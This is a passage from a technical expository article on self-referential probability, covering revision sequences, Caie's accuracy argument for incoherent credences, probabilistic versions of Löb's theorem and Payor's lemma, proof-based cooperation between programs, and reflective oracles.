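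For some sentences the fractions have no limit. The thesis constructs a sentence V that is true at a stage if P('V') is at most 0.4, or if P('V') is between 0.4 and 0.6 and V was true at the previous stage. Once V is true, it stays true until the fraction reaches 0.6, and then it stays false until the fraction falls to 0.4. Each swing takes about half as many stages as came before it, so the swings take longer each time without getting smaller. At the limit, the rules of the construction allow infinitely many values for P('V').

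Every stage after the start is classical and coherent, but the theory doesn't say which stage, if any, gives the credences that a rational agent should have. The three treatments of H compare as follows:

| | Logic | Probability of H | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open intervals | Classical | 0.5 | Accurate to within any margin |
| Kripkean semantics | Non-classical for open sentences | From 0 to 1 | Exact, but requires nothing about H |
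| Revision | Classical | Changes from stage to stage | Reflects earlier stages |

### Caie's argument for incoherence

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie questions the requirement that credences be coherent. One of the main arguments for that requirement, which goes back to James Joyce in 1998, is that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. The inaccuracy of a credence is the squared difference between it and the sentence's truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. An agent's total inaccuracy is the sum over all the sentences under consideration.

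Suppose you give "it will rain" a credence of 0.5 and "it will not rain" a credence of 1. Your total squared error is 1.25 if it rains and 0.25 if it doesn't. With credences of 0.25 and 0.75, it would be 1.125 if it rains and 0.125 if it doesn't. The coherent pair has the lower error in both cases, and for every incoherent pair there is a coherent pair that does the same.

The comparison assumes that the weather doesn't depend on your credences, whereas the truth of H does. Caie therefore proposes that an agent should judge each set of credences only by its accuracy in the world that would be actual if the agent had them. Here are some of the possibilities for H and its negation:

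| Credence in H | Credence in not-H | Is H true? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | 0.2601 + 0 = 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The open-interval agent's pair, (0.5, 0.5), is the best a coherent agent can do. Coherent credences p and 1 − p score 2p² if p is at least 0.5 and 2(1 − p)² if p is lower, so the score is never below 0.5. The incoherent pair (0.5, 1) scores 0.25, the lowest of any pair. (Campbell-Moore's thesis, which sets out this argument, averages over the two sentences where the table adds, so its scores are half as large.) The coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) would score lower than (0.5, 1) if H stayed false, but an agent that moved to it would make H true.

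An agent with credence 0.5 in H and credence 1 in its negation has some self-knowledge. It is correctly certain that H is false, and therefore that its credence in H is at least 0.5. Oddly, it keeps a credence of 0.5 in a sentence it is certain is false. It can't improve on this, because any lower credence would make H true.

Caie has also attacked van Fraassen's calibration argument for coherence, which starts from the idea that it is good for credences to be *calibrated* (Mahtani 2014, *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*). Calibration requires, for example, that about 70% of the claims to which you give a credence of 0.7 are true. According to Caie, this argument also stops supporting coherence once one adapts it to sentences about the agent's own credences.

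### What else Caie's rule would require

Coherence is not the only thing that an agent has to give up under Caie's rule. Campbell-Moore's thesis works out several other consequences.

- **Introspection fails.** Take a sentence equivalent to "my credence in this sentence is at most 0.5". The rule recommends a credence of 0.5, which makes the sentence true. The agent's credence is then at most 0.5, but the agent is only 50% confident that it is.
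- **Equivalent sentences get different credences.** "H or 0 = 1" is obviously equivalent to H. If an agent considers these two sentences together, the best credences are 0.5 in H and 0 in "H or 0 = 1". Benya Fallenstein pointed this out.
- **Credences can be negative.** Take a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is above −0.25 and below 0.5. A credence of −0.25 makes it false and scores only 0.0625, whereas no credence from 0 to 1 scores below 0.25. One can exclude negative numbers by decree, but Caie's rule provides no reason to.

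The failure of introspection matters most, because Caie argued against coherence partly on the grounds that it conflicts with introspection. Campbell-Moore argues in a reply to Caie (abstract on PhilPeople) that coherence is not to blame for that conflict. An agent that follows Caie's rule gives up coherence and still can't always have introspection.

The recommendations also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. Consider a sentence that is true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, and also true if that credence is at most 0.6 and the credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Two pairs of credences compete:

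| Measure | Score of (0.5, 0) | Score of (0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Squared error favours the second pair and the other two measures favour the first. Absolute error is not *proper*, since even for an ordinary proposition, an agent that is 70% confident can expect a better score by claiming to be 100% confident. But excluding it would not remove the disagreement, because the logarithmic score, which penalises confidence in falsehoods more and more steeply, is proper. The traditional argument does not depend on the choice of measure in this way, because every measure in a wide class leads to coherence.

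Campbell-Moore shows that if an agent bets at odds equal to its credences, minimising absolute error under Caie's rule is the same as minimising one version of the agent's guaranteed loss. Such an agent will therefore sometimes accept a larger guaranteed loss than it has to if it follows Caie's rule with squared error instead. Campbell-Moore thinks that an agent should not bet at those odds when its credence affects the outcome.

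A determined defender of Caie could accept all these consequences, and Campbell-Moore doesn't claim to have refuted Caie. But the consequences make it more attractive to reject his rule and return to the traditional way of judging accuracy, provided one can explain how that applies to sentences like H.

### Should the agent hold the world fixed?

Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein provide such an explanation by distinguishing the accuracy of the *act* of adopting credences from the accuracy of the credences themselves. Credences are good to the extent they fit the world, and an agent gets no credit for changing the world to fit its credences. The agent should therefore hold the world fixed when it compares possible credences.

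But an agent can hold the world fixed in more than one way. Suppose it currently has a credence of 1/3 in H and 2/3 in not-H. The thesis compares three questions that it might ask:

| Question | Best credences in H and not-H |
|---|---|
| Which credences would be most accurate if I adopted them? | 0.5 and 1 |
| Which have the best expected accuracy, according to my present credences? | 1/3 and 2/3 |
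| Which are most accurate in the world as my present credences have made it? | 1 and 0 |

Caie's rule uses the question in the top row. An agent that instead judges its credences by their expected accuracy will be satisfied with any coherent credences, as long as the accuracy measure is proper. Campbell-Moore objects that this standard is too lenient. Sophie is certain that a coin has landed tails, but she is also certain that she gives credence 1 to heads and credence 1 to not-heads. Her credences are coherent, so they have the best expected accuracy when she calculates it from those same credences, even though she is completely wrong about her own credence in heads. The calculation ignores the fact that the symbol P stands for Sophie's own credences.

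Campbell-Moore therefore prefers the question in the bottom row for an agent that knows its own credences. Such an agent knows its credence in H is 1/3, so it knows H is true, and the most accurate credence in a true sentence is 1. Once it moves to 1, H is false and it should move to 0, which makes H true again, so no credence in H satisfies this standard.

These moves are the steps of a revision sequence. The thesis shows that if the agent is uncertain which world it is in, and weights the worlds by its measure, each improvement in estimated accuracy is exactly one step in another version of the revision theory, which uses that measure in place of fractions of stages. Accuracy also supports the Kripkean ranges. Suppose we score the lower end of each range by counting open sentences as 0, and the upper end by counting them as 1. If the agent's range for H is 0 to 1, H is open, so the best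 range for H is also 0 to 1, whereas any single credence in H would make a different credence more accurate.

The open-interval agent escapes the cycle because it doesn't know which side of 0.5 its credence in H is on, so it can't tell whether H is true. Because it is coherent, its credences also have the best expected accuracy, judged by those same credences. It also differs from Sophie, because the outer reflection principle keeps its beliefs about its credences within any margin of the truth. Someone who accepts both the expected-accuracy standard and the outer principle can therefore defend a credence of 0.5 in H without using revision sequences or ranges. Caie would still object that another pair of credences would have been more accurate.

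Holding the world fixed is less attractive when a belief can make itself true. Suppose Alice has a different boss, who will promote her if and only if she is more than 50% confident that he will. If she starts out 20% confident, she will not be promoted, so if she holds the world fixed, she should drop to 0 and stay there. If she starts out 80% confident, she should rise to 1 and stay there. Both final credences are perfectly accurate, and which one she reaches depends only on where she started.

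Caie's rule would let Alice move from 20% to certainty, but it would equally let her move to 0. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, so accuracy alone gives her no reason to prefer either. She could choose certainty because she wants the promotion. This would not be ordinary wishful thinking, since her belief would be true, but she would be choosing it for a practical reason, and accuracy arguments were meant to show what an agent should believe regardless of what it wants.

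## Does Löb's theorem hold for probabilistic belief?

Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief, but Payor's lemma, a simpler result with some of the same uses, still holds. If a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, the system trivially proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence. Alice, by contrast, has two accurate beliefs to choose from when her second boss makes her belief self-fulfilling. If a version of the theorem held for high probability, it would similarly force the agent to give the truth-teller K probability 1. It would also bring back the Löbian obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities.

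### Three facts about provability

Write □φ for "φ is provable". The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about provability, called the derivability conditions. Participants in a MIRI workshop in 2013 looked for probabilistic counterparts, in which "φ has probability at least 1 − a" replaces "φ is provable":

| | Provability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If the system proves φ, it proves □φ | If the system proves φ, it proves P('φ') ≥ 1 − a |
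| Introspection | The system proves □φ → □□φ | The system proves: if P('φ') ≥ 1 − a, then "P('φ') ≥ 1 − a − b" has probability at least 1 − c |
| Distribution | The system proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | The system proves: if P('φ → ψ') ≥ 1 − a and P('φ') ≥ 1 − b, then P('ψ') ≥ 1 − a − b |

The letters a, b and c stand for positive rational numbers, which can be as small as one likes.

Necessitation holds for provability because a proof is a finite object that the system can check. Introspection holds because there is a procedure for turning a proof of φ into a proof that φ is provable. Distribution holds because combining a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.

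With probabilities, distribution loses some confidence. If φ → ψ and φ each have probability 0.9, the probability of ψ may be only 0.8, because ψ can fail in the 10% of cases where φ → ψ fails and in the separate 10% where φ fails. A commenter thought the two probabilities should be multiplied, but the result, 0.81, is slightly too high as a lower bound.

Introspection also needs some slack, b, because the agent knows its own probabilities only to within a margin. The system proves a separate theorem for each value of b, but it must not combine them into a single belief about all positive b, because that would remove the slack.

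### Where the proof stops

*Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* introduces Löb's proof with a paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true, so Santa Claus exists.

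Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Suppose the system proves □φ → φ, and let L be a sentence equivalent to □L → φ.

1. The system proves L → (□L → φ), so by necessitation it proves that this implication is provable.
2. Using distribution twice, it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. By introspection, it proves □L → □□L, and therefore □L → □φ.
4. Since it also proves □φ → φ, it proves □L → φ.
5. This is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. By necessitation it proves □L, and by step 4 it proves φ.

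Now suppose that the system proves "if P('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ", and let L be equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then φ". We can follow the same steps, with a slack of 0.001 wherever the conditions need one:

1. By necessitation, the implication from L to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then φ" has probability at least 0.999.
2. Suppose that P('L') ≥ 0.951. By distribution, "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then φ" has probability at least 0.95.
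3. By introspection, "P('L') ≥ 0.95" has probability at least 0.999.
4. By distribution again, P('φ') is at least 0.949. This is more than 0.9, so φ is true.

The system has proved "if P('L') ≥ 0.951, then φ". To prove L, it would have to prove the same statement with 0.95 in place of 0.951, but the slack in introspection keeps this proof from reaching 0.95. The confidence lost in distribution is not an obstacle, because the gap between 0.95 and 0.9 is large enough to absorb it. Reducing the introspection slack brings the 0.951 threshold closer to 0.95, but the proof never covers 0.95 itself. With no slack, the system could prove L and then φ, as in the original proof.

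The outer reflection principle gives a reason for the slack other than blocking the theorem. One commenter had asked for such a reason, and nobody gave one. When φ is "0 = 1", L is equivalent to "P('L') < 0.95", which is the 30% sentence with a different threshold. An agent that satisfies the outer principle therefore gives L a probability of exactly 0.95, the only value that the proof cannot reach with any amount of slack.

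### A counterexample

The commenters also asked whether a different proof might succeed. None can, if the system satisfies necessitation and also proves that the probabilities of φ and not-φ add up to 1, for every φ:

1. The system refutes "0 = 1", so by necessitation it proves that the negation of "0 = 1" has probability at least 0.99.
2. It therefore proves that P('0 = 1') is at most 0.01.
3. So it proves that "P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9" is false. A false statement implies everything, so it proves "if P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1".

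If Löb's theorem held for a probability of at least 0.9, the system would prove 0 = 1. The same argument works for any threshold above 0, and also if the system knows only that the two probabilities add up to something arbitrarily close to 1. The argument fails at step 1 if provability replaces probability, because the system would have to prove its own consistency to prove that "0 = 1" is not provable.

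The counterexample also shows that the slack in introspection is unavoidable. A system that satisfied all three conditions without it could carry out Löb's proof, and if the system could also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it would prove 0 = 1.

Someone asked how we know that a system with these properties is consistent, and was told in 2013 that nobody had built one yet. RKf, the minimal system of Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, is consistent and includes both assumptions of the counterexample, so the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false in at least one consistent system.

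A related objection was that the three conditions had been assumed, and not shown to hold for Christiano's P. One commenter was sure only of necessitation. The theory T in Christiano's theorem need not have any axioms about P, so we have to read "the system proves φ" as "P gives φ probability 1". On this reading, all three conditions follow from the outer principle and coherence:

- **Necessitation:** if P(φ) = 1, the agent is certain that P('φ') is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on.
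- **Introspection:** this is the law with two small tolerances, and the outer principle makes the agent certain of each of its cases.
- **Distribution:** suppose the agent gave positive probability to a case in which P('φ → ψ') ≥ 0.9 and P('φ') ≥ 0.9, but P('ψ') is below 0.799. By the contrapositive of the outer principle, P(φ → ψ) and P(φ) are both at least 0.9, so P(ψ) is at least 0.8. The agent is then certain that P('ψ') is above 0.799, which contradicts the supposition. This proves distribution with a little extra slack, which Löb's proof can afford.

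The counterexample works under even weaker assumptions. An agent that satisfies the outer principle gives "0 = 1" probability 0, so it is certain that P('0 = 1') is below 0.9, and therefore certain of the implication in step 3. K is a second counterexample, because every such agent is certain that if P('K') > 0.5, then K, yet some give K probability 0.

*Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* reports a failed attempt to settle truth-tellers like K. Let N be equivalent to "if P('N') > 0, then P('φ') = 1". The argument shows that this conditional holds for the agent's actual probabilities, so N is true. But if P(φ) is below 1, then P(N) = 0, so the agent is certain that N is false. The agent cannot recognise that N is true, because N amounts to "P('N') = 0 or P('φ') = 1", and the outer principle gives no certainty about exact values. Replacing ">" with "≥" only moves the problem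 to the introspection step, where the agent would then need exact knowledge.

*Comparing Payor and Loeb* (Abram Demski, 2025) gives a simple reason why the theorem had to fail. Here *reliability* is the condition □φ → φ, which means that φ is true if it is believed, and *trust* is belief in reliability. Löb's theorem makes trust in one's belief about φ equivalent to belief in φ. This is absurd for probabilities, because someone who thinks she is very unlikely to win the lottery can trust that judgment without believing that she will win.

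### A probability above zero

The counterexample leaves one case open, namely whether a system that proves "if P('φ') > 0, then φ" must also prove φ. For "0 = 1", necessitation with slack shows only that the probability is below 0.01, below 0.001 and so on, which does not rule out an infinitesimal probability.

Even if the theorem held here, it would do little harm. Nearly every sentence that the agent has not ruled out has a probability above 0, so an agent that knows that P('φ') > 0 implies φ has good reason to accept φ. With Christiano's P, such an agent gives φ probability 0 or 1, because if P(φ) > 0, the outer principle makes the agent certain that P('φ') > 0, and therefore certain of φ.

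The second possibility occurs. The repaired existence proof allows T to include the axiom P('0 = 1') = 0, since this is true of every coherent assignment. The agent is then certain that if P('0 = 1') > 0, then 0 = 1, but it gives "0 = 1" probability 0. The theorem also fails in this last case in RKf, which proves that this probability is exactly 0.

### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch published an alternative to Löb's theorem, which he credits to James Payor, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Loeb's Theorem* (2023):

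if the system proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then it proves φ.

In Demski's terms, if the system proves that trust is enough to make φ true, then φ is true. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) illustrates this with a group of people, where φ is "everyone in the group cooperates". Reliability then means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. This is not guaranteed, since a verifier may have bugs and people may misunderstand themselves. By the lemma, if everyone will cooperate once the group has verified its own reliability, then everyone cooperates.

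The proof is short:

1. The system proves φ → (□φ → φ), because anything implies a true statement.
2. By necessitation and distribution, it proves □φ → □(□φ → φ).
3. By assumption, it proves □(□φ → φ) → φ.
4. From steps 2 and 3, it proves □φ → φ.
5. By necessitation, it proves □(□φ → φ).
6. From steps 3 and 5, it proves φ.

Critch counts about six lines of logic in the proof, compared with about eighteen in an argument that begins by proving Löb's theorem. The proof needs no auxiliary sentence L. More importantly for probability, it never uses introspection, which is where Löb's proof broke down.

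### Demski's probabilistic proof

Demski adapted the lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), with a request that readers check his maths because the result seemed "too good to be true". Fix a threshold c strictly between 0 and 1, say 0.9, and say that the agent *believes* φ if P('φ') > c. The proof needs two rules:

- If the system proves φ, it proves P('φ') = 1.
- If the system proves φ → ψ, it proves P('φ') ≤ P('ψ').

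The first rule gives necessitation, since 1 is above the threshold. The second gives *weak distributivity*, meaning that if the system proves φ → ψ, it also proves that the agent believes ψ if it believes φ.

Full distributivity would also apply when the agent merely believes φ → ψ. It fails for a threshold of 0.9, because the agent might believe both φ → ψ and φ yet give ψ a probability only slightly above 0.8. In general, the threshold falls from c to 2c − 1, so a proof that used full distributivity would have to work with weaker and weaker kinds of belief.

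Payor's proof uses distribution only in step 2, where weak distributivity is enough. That φ implies "if the agent believes φ, then φ" is a tautology that the system proves rather than merely believes, so the quoted sentence must be at least as probable as φ. If the agent is more than 90% confident of φ, it is therefore also more than 90% confident of the quoted sentence. The other steps remain valid without changes.

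Demski did not verify that his rules describe a reasonable agent. The two rules are consistent for a silly reason, since one can give every sentence probability 1. To exclude this, he suggested two more:

- If the system refutes φ, it proves P('φ') = 0.
- The system proves P('φ') + P('ψ') = P('φ and ψ') + P('φ or ψ').

He worried that sentences such as H might make the four rules inconsistent, because the rules put facts about the agent's probabilities into the same logic that the agent has beliefs about. He derived something resembling the reflection principle of the 2013 paper, namely that if the system proves a < P('φ') < b, it also proves that this statement has probability 1. But the same reasoning works for closed intervals, which the 2013 paper has to exclude, so he was unsure how the two systems were related. When a reader under Demski's post asked about two of his remarks about the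 rules, he agreed that he had been using axioms beyond the first two rules.

The consistency of RKf answers Demski's main worry. RKf already contains necessitation, the law for negations and the addition law, so three of his rules are immediate. The remaining one takes a short calculation. If RKf proves φ → ψ, it proves that "not-φ or ψ" has probability 1. By the addition law,

1 = P('not-φ') + P('ψ') − P('not-φ and ψ').

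Since P('not-φ') = 1 − P('φ'), this gives P('ψ') = P('φ') + P('not-φ and ψ'), which is at least P('φ'). All four rules therefore hold in a consistent system, and so does the probabilistic lemma, for every threshold. The closed intervals do not cause a contradiction because the rule applies only to bounds the system can prove, not to every true bound on P. This argument does not settle how uncertain such an agent can be, because the consistency proof for RKf uses an agent with no uncertainty.

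### The lemma and open intervals

In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) claims that the lemma also holds in Christiano's logic. The proof assumes that P gives probability 1 to exactly those sentences that the theory T proves. Demski objected that this assumption is false, because U, the sentence equivalent to "P('U') < 1", has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. In a later note, Kumar called the framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of the core intuitions.

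We can avoid Demski's objection by again reading "the system proves φ" as "P gives φ probability 1". Necessitation then follows from the outer principle. Weak distributivity almost follows too, but Kumar's proof has a second gap, at the exact threshold. Suppose the agent is certain that φ implies ψ, and P(φ) is 0.9 or less. Kumar concludes that the agent cannot think it believes φ, so weak distributivity holds trivially. This is correct when P(φ) is below 0.9. When P(φ) is exactly 0.9, the agent may think that P('φ') is infinitesimally above the threshold and that P('ψ') is not.

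The lemma can fail at this point. Let φ be equivalent to "P('ψ') > 0.9", where ψ is the sentence "if P('φ') > 0.9, then φ". This satisfies the lemma's assumption, so by the lemma φ should have probability 1. But the fixed-point proof provides an agent that satisfies the outer principle and gives both φ and ψ probability exactly 0.9. This agent gives a 10% chance to the following holding together: φ is false, P('φ') is just above 0.9, and P('ψ') is at most 0.9. Since φ logically implies ψ, the agent gives a 10% chance to its own incoherence.

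We can repair this by making the agent certain that P('φ') ≤ P('ψ') whenever φ implies ψ by logic alone. These inequalities are true of every coherent assignment, so the repaired existence proof lets us add them to T. Payor's lemma holds for the resulting agent because Demski's six steps need nothing else. Kumar's conclusion is therefore correct for an agent that is certain of these inequalities, but not for every agent that satisfies the outer principle.

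Kumar also tried to adapt the lemma to reflective oracles in *Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles*, an unpolished draft that he warns is probably wrong in places.

### Cooperation

The intended application is cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code, where each cooperates because it expects the others to. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to get this kind of cooperation between programs in a game where each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

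*Comparing Payor and Loeb* points out that proof-based cooperation is fragile. It can depend on whether an agent reasons in Peano arithmetic or in a slightly stronger system, which should hardly matter to someone confident that both are sound. This is a reason to want a probabilistic version. In Kumar's version, each agent cooperates if it is confident enough of the statement "if P('E') > e, then E", where E is "everyone cooperates" and e is the highest of the agents' thresholds. If the highest threshold is met, so are the others, and everyone cooperates by the probabilistic lemma.

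A commenter extended this to unreliable agents. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability above 0.9 when the condition is met. With three agents, the lemma then proves that E has a probability above 0.7. Demski pointed out that this result is looser than it seems, because the system has proved something about its own probability for E. We should expect cooperation only if that probability is accurate.

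Kumar describes the strategy as cooperating only if there are no defectors, but with probabilities it does not work that way. Add a fourth member to the group who always defects, and let the others know this:

1. The others are certain that E is false, so P(E) = 0.
2. They are therefore certain that P('E') is not above e.
3. So they are certain of "if P('E') > e, then E", because its condition is false.
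4. This is all that their rule requires, so they cooperate with a known defector.

The comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Loeb's Theorem* raise this problem for provability. An agent that could prove that there is no proof of E would cooperate for no good reason. Payor replied that Löb's theorem rules this out, because the agent can never prove that something has no proof of any length. Probabilistic agents lack this protection because they can know that E is improbable. This fact, which refuted Löb's theorem for probability, also makes this kind of cooperation exploitable.

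If each agent instead cooperates only when P('E') > 0.9, the agents following this rule don't cooperate with the defector. But in a group where everyone follows it, E is equivalent to "P('E') > 0.9", which makes it a truth-teller like K. The outer principle allows E to have probability 1, in which case everyone cooperates, or probability 0, in which case nobody does. The lemma removes this ambiguity for Payor's rule, but agents following Payor's rule also cooperate with the defector.

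Even for provability, it is unclear how much Payor's approach adds to Löb's. Payor presented several related designs in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Loeb* (2023), then wrote that they might be closer to Löb's theorem than he had thought. In a later note on the same post, he again leaned towards thinking they were better founded, but had no good explanation why.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) finds the approach more natural. It uses diagrams of possible worlds in which each added world represents another level of the players imagining each other. Payor-style cooperation takes two such worlds and Löb-style cooperation takes four. The program in the post cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate given a proof of its own cooperation. A follow-up in July 2026 reported that this program was "just the original FairBot", the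 2014 paper's program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. A comment on Critch's post had already derived the equivalence. The derivation uses introspection, so the two programs might still differ once probability replaces proof.

With Löb's theorem, an agent can handle many different decisions the same way, by searching for the best outcome that it can prove will follow from one of its actions. Critch's rule applies only to a game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperation. Demski tried to generalize the rule by analogy with the Löb-based procedure, but the link between the two depends on Löb's theorem and so fails for probabilities. He had no replacement, and the forum's reference page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes probabilistic cooperation as something the lemma would provide "if it works out".

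## How do reflective oracles carry the idea over to programs?

The programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma predict each other by searching for proofs. They can't simply run each other, because if program A runs program B to see what B will do, and B does the same with A, neither ever finishes.

No cleverer procedure works for every program, since a program could apply the procedure to itself and then output the opposite. To study what lies beyond such limits, computer scientists imagine an *oracle*, a device that programs can consult and that may answer questions no program could. A halting oracle, for example, tells whether a given ordinary program will ever stop, but it cannot in general predict programs that consult it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that with a stronger deterministic oracle, one can compute the best predictions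 about programs that use the weaker oracle, but not about programs that use the stronger one. The result is a hierarchy of oracles like Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the hierarchy by using a single oracle that sometimes answers at random. The output probabilities of programs replace the probabilities of sentences, and consulting the oracle replaces the symbol P.

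### The definition

The programs can toss coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1. A question to the oracle consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a rational number p from 0 to 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle is *reflective* if it obeys these rules for every p and every M that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
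- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any fixed chance of each.

Leaving the oracle's answers to ties unconstrained serves the same purpose as the open intervals. A program can find M's probability to any accuracy by asking the oracle to compare it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval about a thousandth wide. A tie does no harm, since the true value is then an endpoint of whichever half the program keeps. But the program can't reliably test whether the probability is exactly 0.3, because the oracle may answer 1 to a tie every time, just as it would if the probability were higher. Likewise, the agent in the 2013 paper knows its own probabilities to within any margin, but not exactly.

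### The liar program

A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene, which serves the same purpose as the diagonal lemma, lets a program use its own source code. A program can therefore ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 0.5, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x is above 0.5, the oracle must answer 1. Then x = 1, and 1 − x = 0, which is not above 0.5.
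- If 1 − x is below 0.5, the oracle must answer 0. Then x = 0, and 1 − x = 1, which is not below 0.5.

So 1 − x = 0.5. Every reflective oracle gives each answer to this question with probability 0.5, and the program outputs 1 half of the time. Repeated queries do not let the program contradict the oracle. If it asks 99 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, the only solution is still x = 0.5.

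The same calculation works for programs modelled on the other self-referring sentences:

| Sentence | Program | Probability of outputting 1 | Chance that the oracle answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: "P('H') < 0.5" | Asks about 0.5, outputs the opposite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G: "P('G') < 0.3" | Asks about 0.3, outputs the opposite | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| U: "P('U') < 1" | Asks about 1, outputs the opposite | 1 | 0 |
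| K: "P('K') > 0.5" | Asks about 0.5, outputs the answer | 0, 0.5 or 1 | The same |

The output probabilities equal those that the outer reflection principle gives the sentences. The 2013 agent also gives "P('G') ≥ 0.3" a probability of 0.7, the same as the chance that the oracle answers 1 in the row for G.

The oracle, however, needs no infinitesimals. The 2013 agent needs them because it is certain of U, which is false. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem for the oracle by taking 0 to mean "at most p" and 1 to mean "at least p". When the probability is exactly p, both are true, so either answer is correct. If 0 instead meant "below 1" in the row for U, the oracle's answer there would be false too.

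### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle's answers depend on what programs do, and what programs do depends on the oracle's answers, so the existence proof has to find both together. It uses two infinite lists of numbers from 0 to 1. One list gives, for each question, the chance that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for each program, the probability that it outputs 1. Starting from any pair of lists, the proof sets out which pairs may replace it:

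- **Questions:** if the old probability for M is above p, the new chance for the question about M and p is 1. If it is below p, the new chance is 0. If it equals p, the new chance can be anything from 0 to 1.
- **Programs:** the new probability for M looks one step ahead. If M begins by tossing a fair coin, for example, it is the average of the old probabilities for the two programs that remain to be run after heads and after tails. If M begins by consulting the oracle, the old chances of the two answers serve as weights. If M has already stopped, its output settles the matter.

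A pair that may replace itself describes a reflective oracle. Such a pair exists by the same extension of Kakutani's theorem used to obtain the 2013 agent. The theorem requires a closed graph, which the freedom on ties again provides.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever, but it doesn't always determine the probability the oracle assigns to their outputting 1. For a program that only loops, this probability only has to be the same at every step, so it can be any number from 0 to 1. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never stops, the oracle can treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.8.

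### What "in the limit" provides

The fixed-point theorem provides no way to find the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that a program can compute at least one reflective oracle in the limit. The program lists all possible questions and searches for answers in stages:

1. At stage k, it proposes a chance of answering 1 for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
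2. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps with the proposed answers, and abandons any run that takes longer or asks a question further down the list. It also allows for the rounding.
3. If the finished runs already show that M outputs 1 with probability above p, the proposed answer must be a certain 1. A similar test applies to 0.
4. If the proposal passes, the program looks for a finer one that covers the next question too. If no finer proposal passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

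Rounding a real reflective oracle gives proposals that pass at every stage, so the search never runs out of them. Each stage has only finitely many proposals, so the program revises its choice there only finitely many times. The choices it finally keeps converge to a reflective oracle.

An agent can stop the program at any time and use its current estimates. But, as with any computation in the limit, the agent never learns how close the estimates are to their limits, and it may be relying on a choice that the search will later reverse.

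No program can remove this uncertainty, for much the same reason that no program can compute P. If a program could compute the oracle's chances of answering 1 to within 1/3, a liar program could use it to compute the chance for the question about itself, without asking the oracle, and output the opposite of the likelier answer. This liar uses no randomness, so the oracle must give a definite answer about it, and an estimate within 1/3 would reveal that answer. The original liar program gets only one random answer each time it asks, so it cannot make the oracle wrong in this way.

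Leike and colleagues also show that no single program can decide which programs stop if it must work with every reflective oracle. An oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it can give the same answer about a program that outputs 1 and one that never stops. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that some reflective oracles, unlike the one the search finds, are not computable even in the limit. Their answers about programs that loop forever are unconstrained, so those answers can encode any sequence.

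### Two players who predict each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each could predict the other, player 1 would match player 2's choice and player 2 would choose the opposite of player 1's, but no pair of choices can satisfy both conditions.

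Game theory's usual solution is to let players choose at random, but it treats them as special objects outside the world that they reason about. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted each player to be an ordinary program in the other's environment. Their players decide with one question to the oracle, using 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For each player there is a test program that outputs 1 with probability

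(expected winnings from heads − expected winnings from tails + 1)/2.

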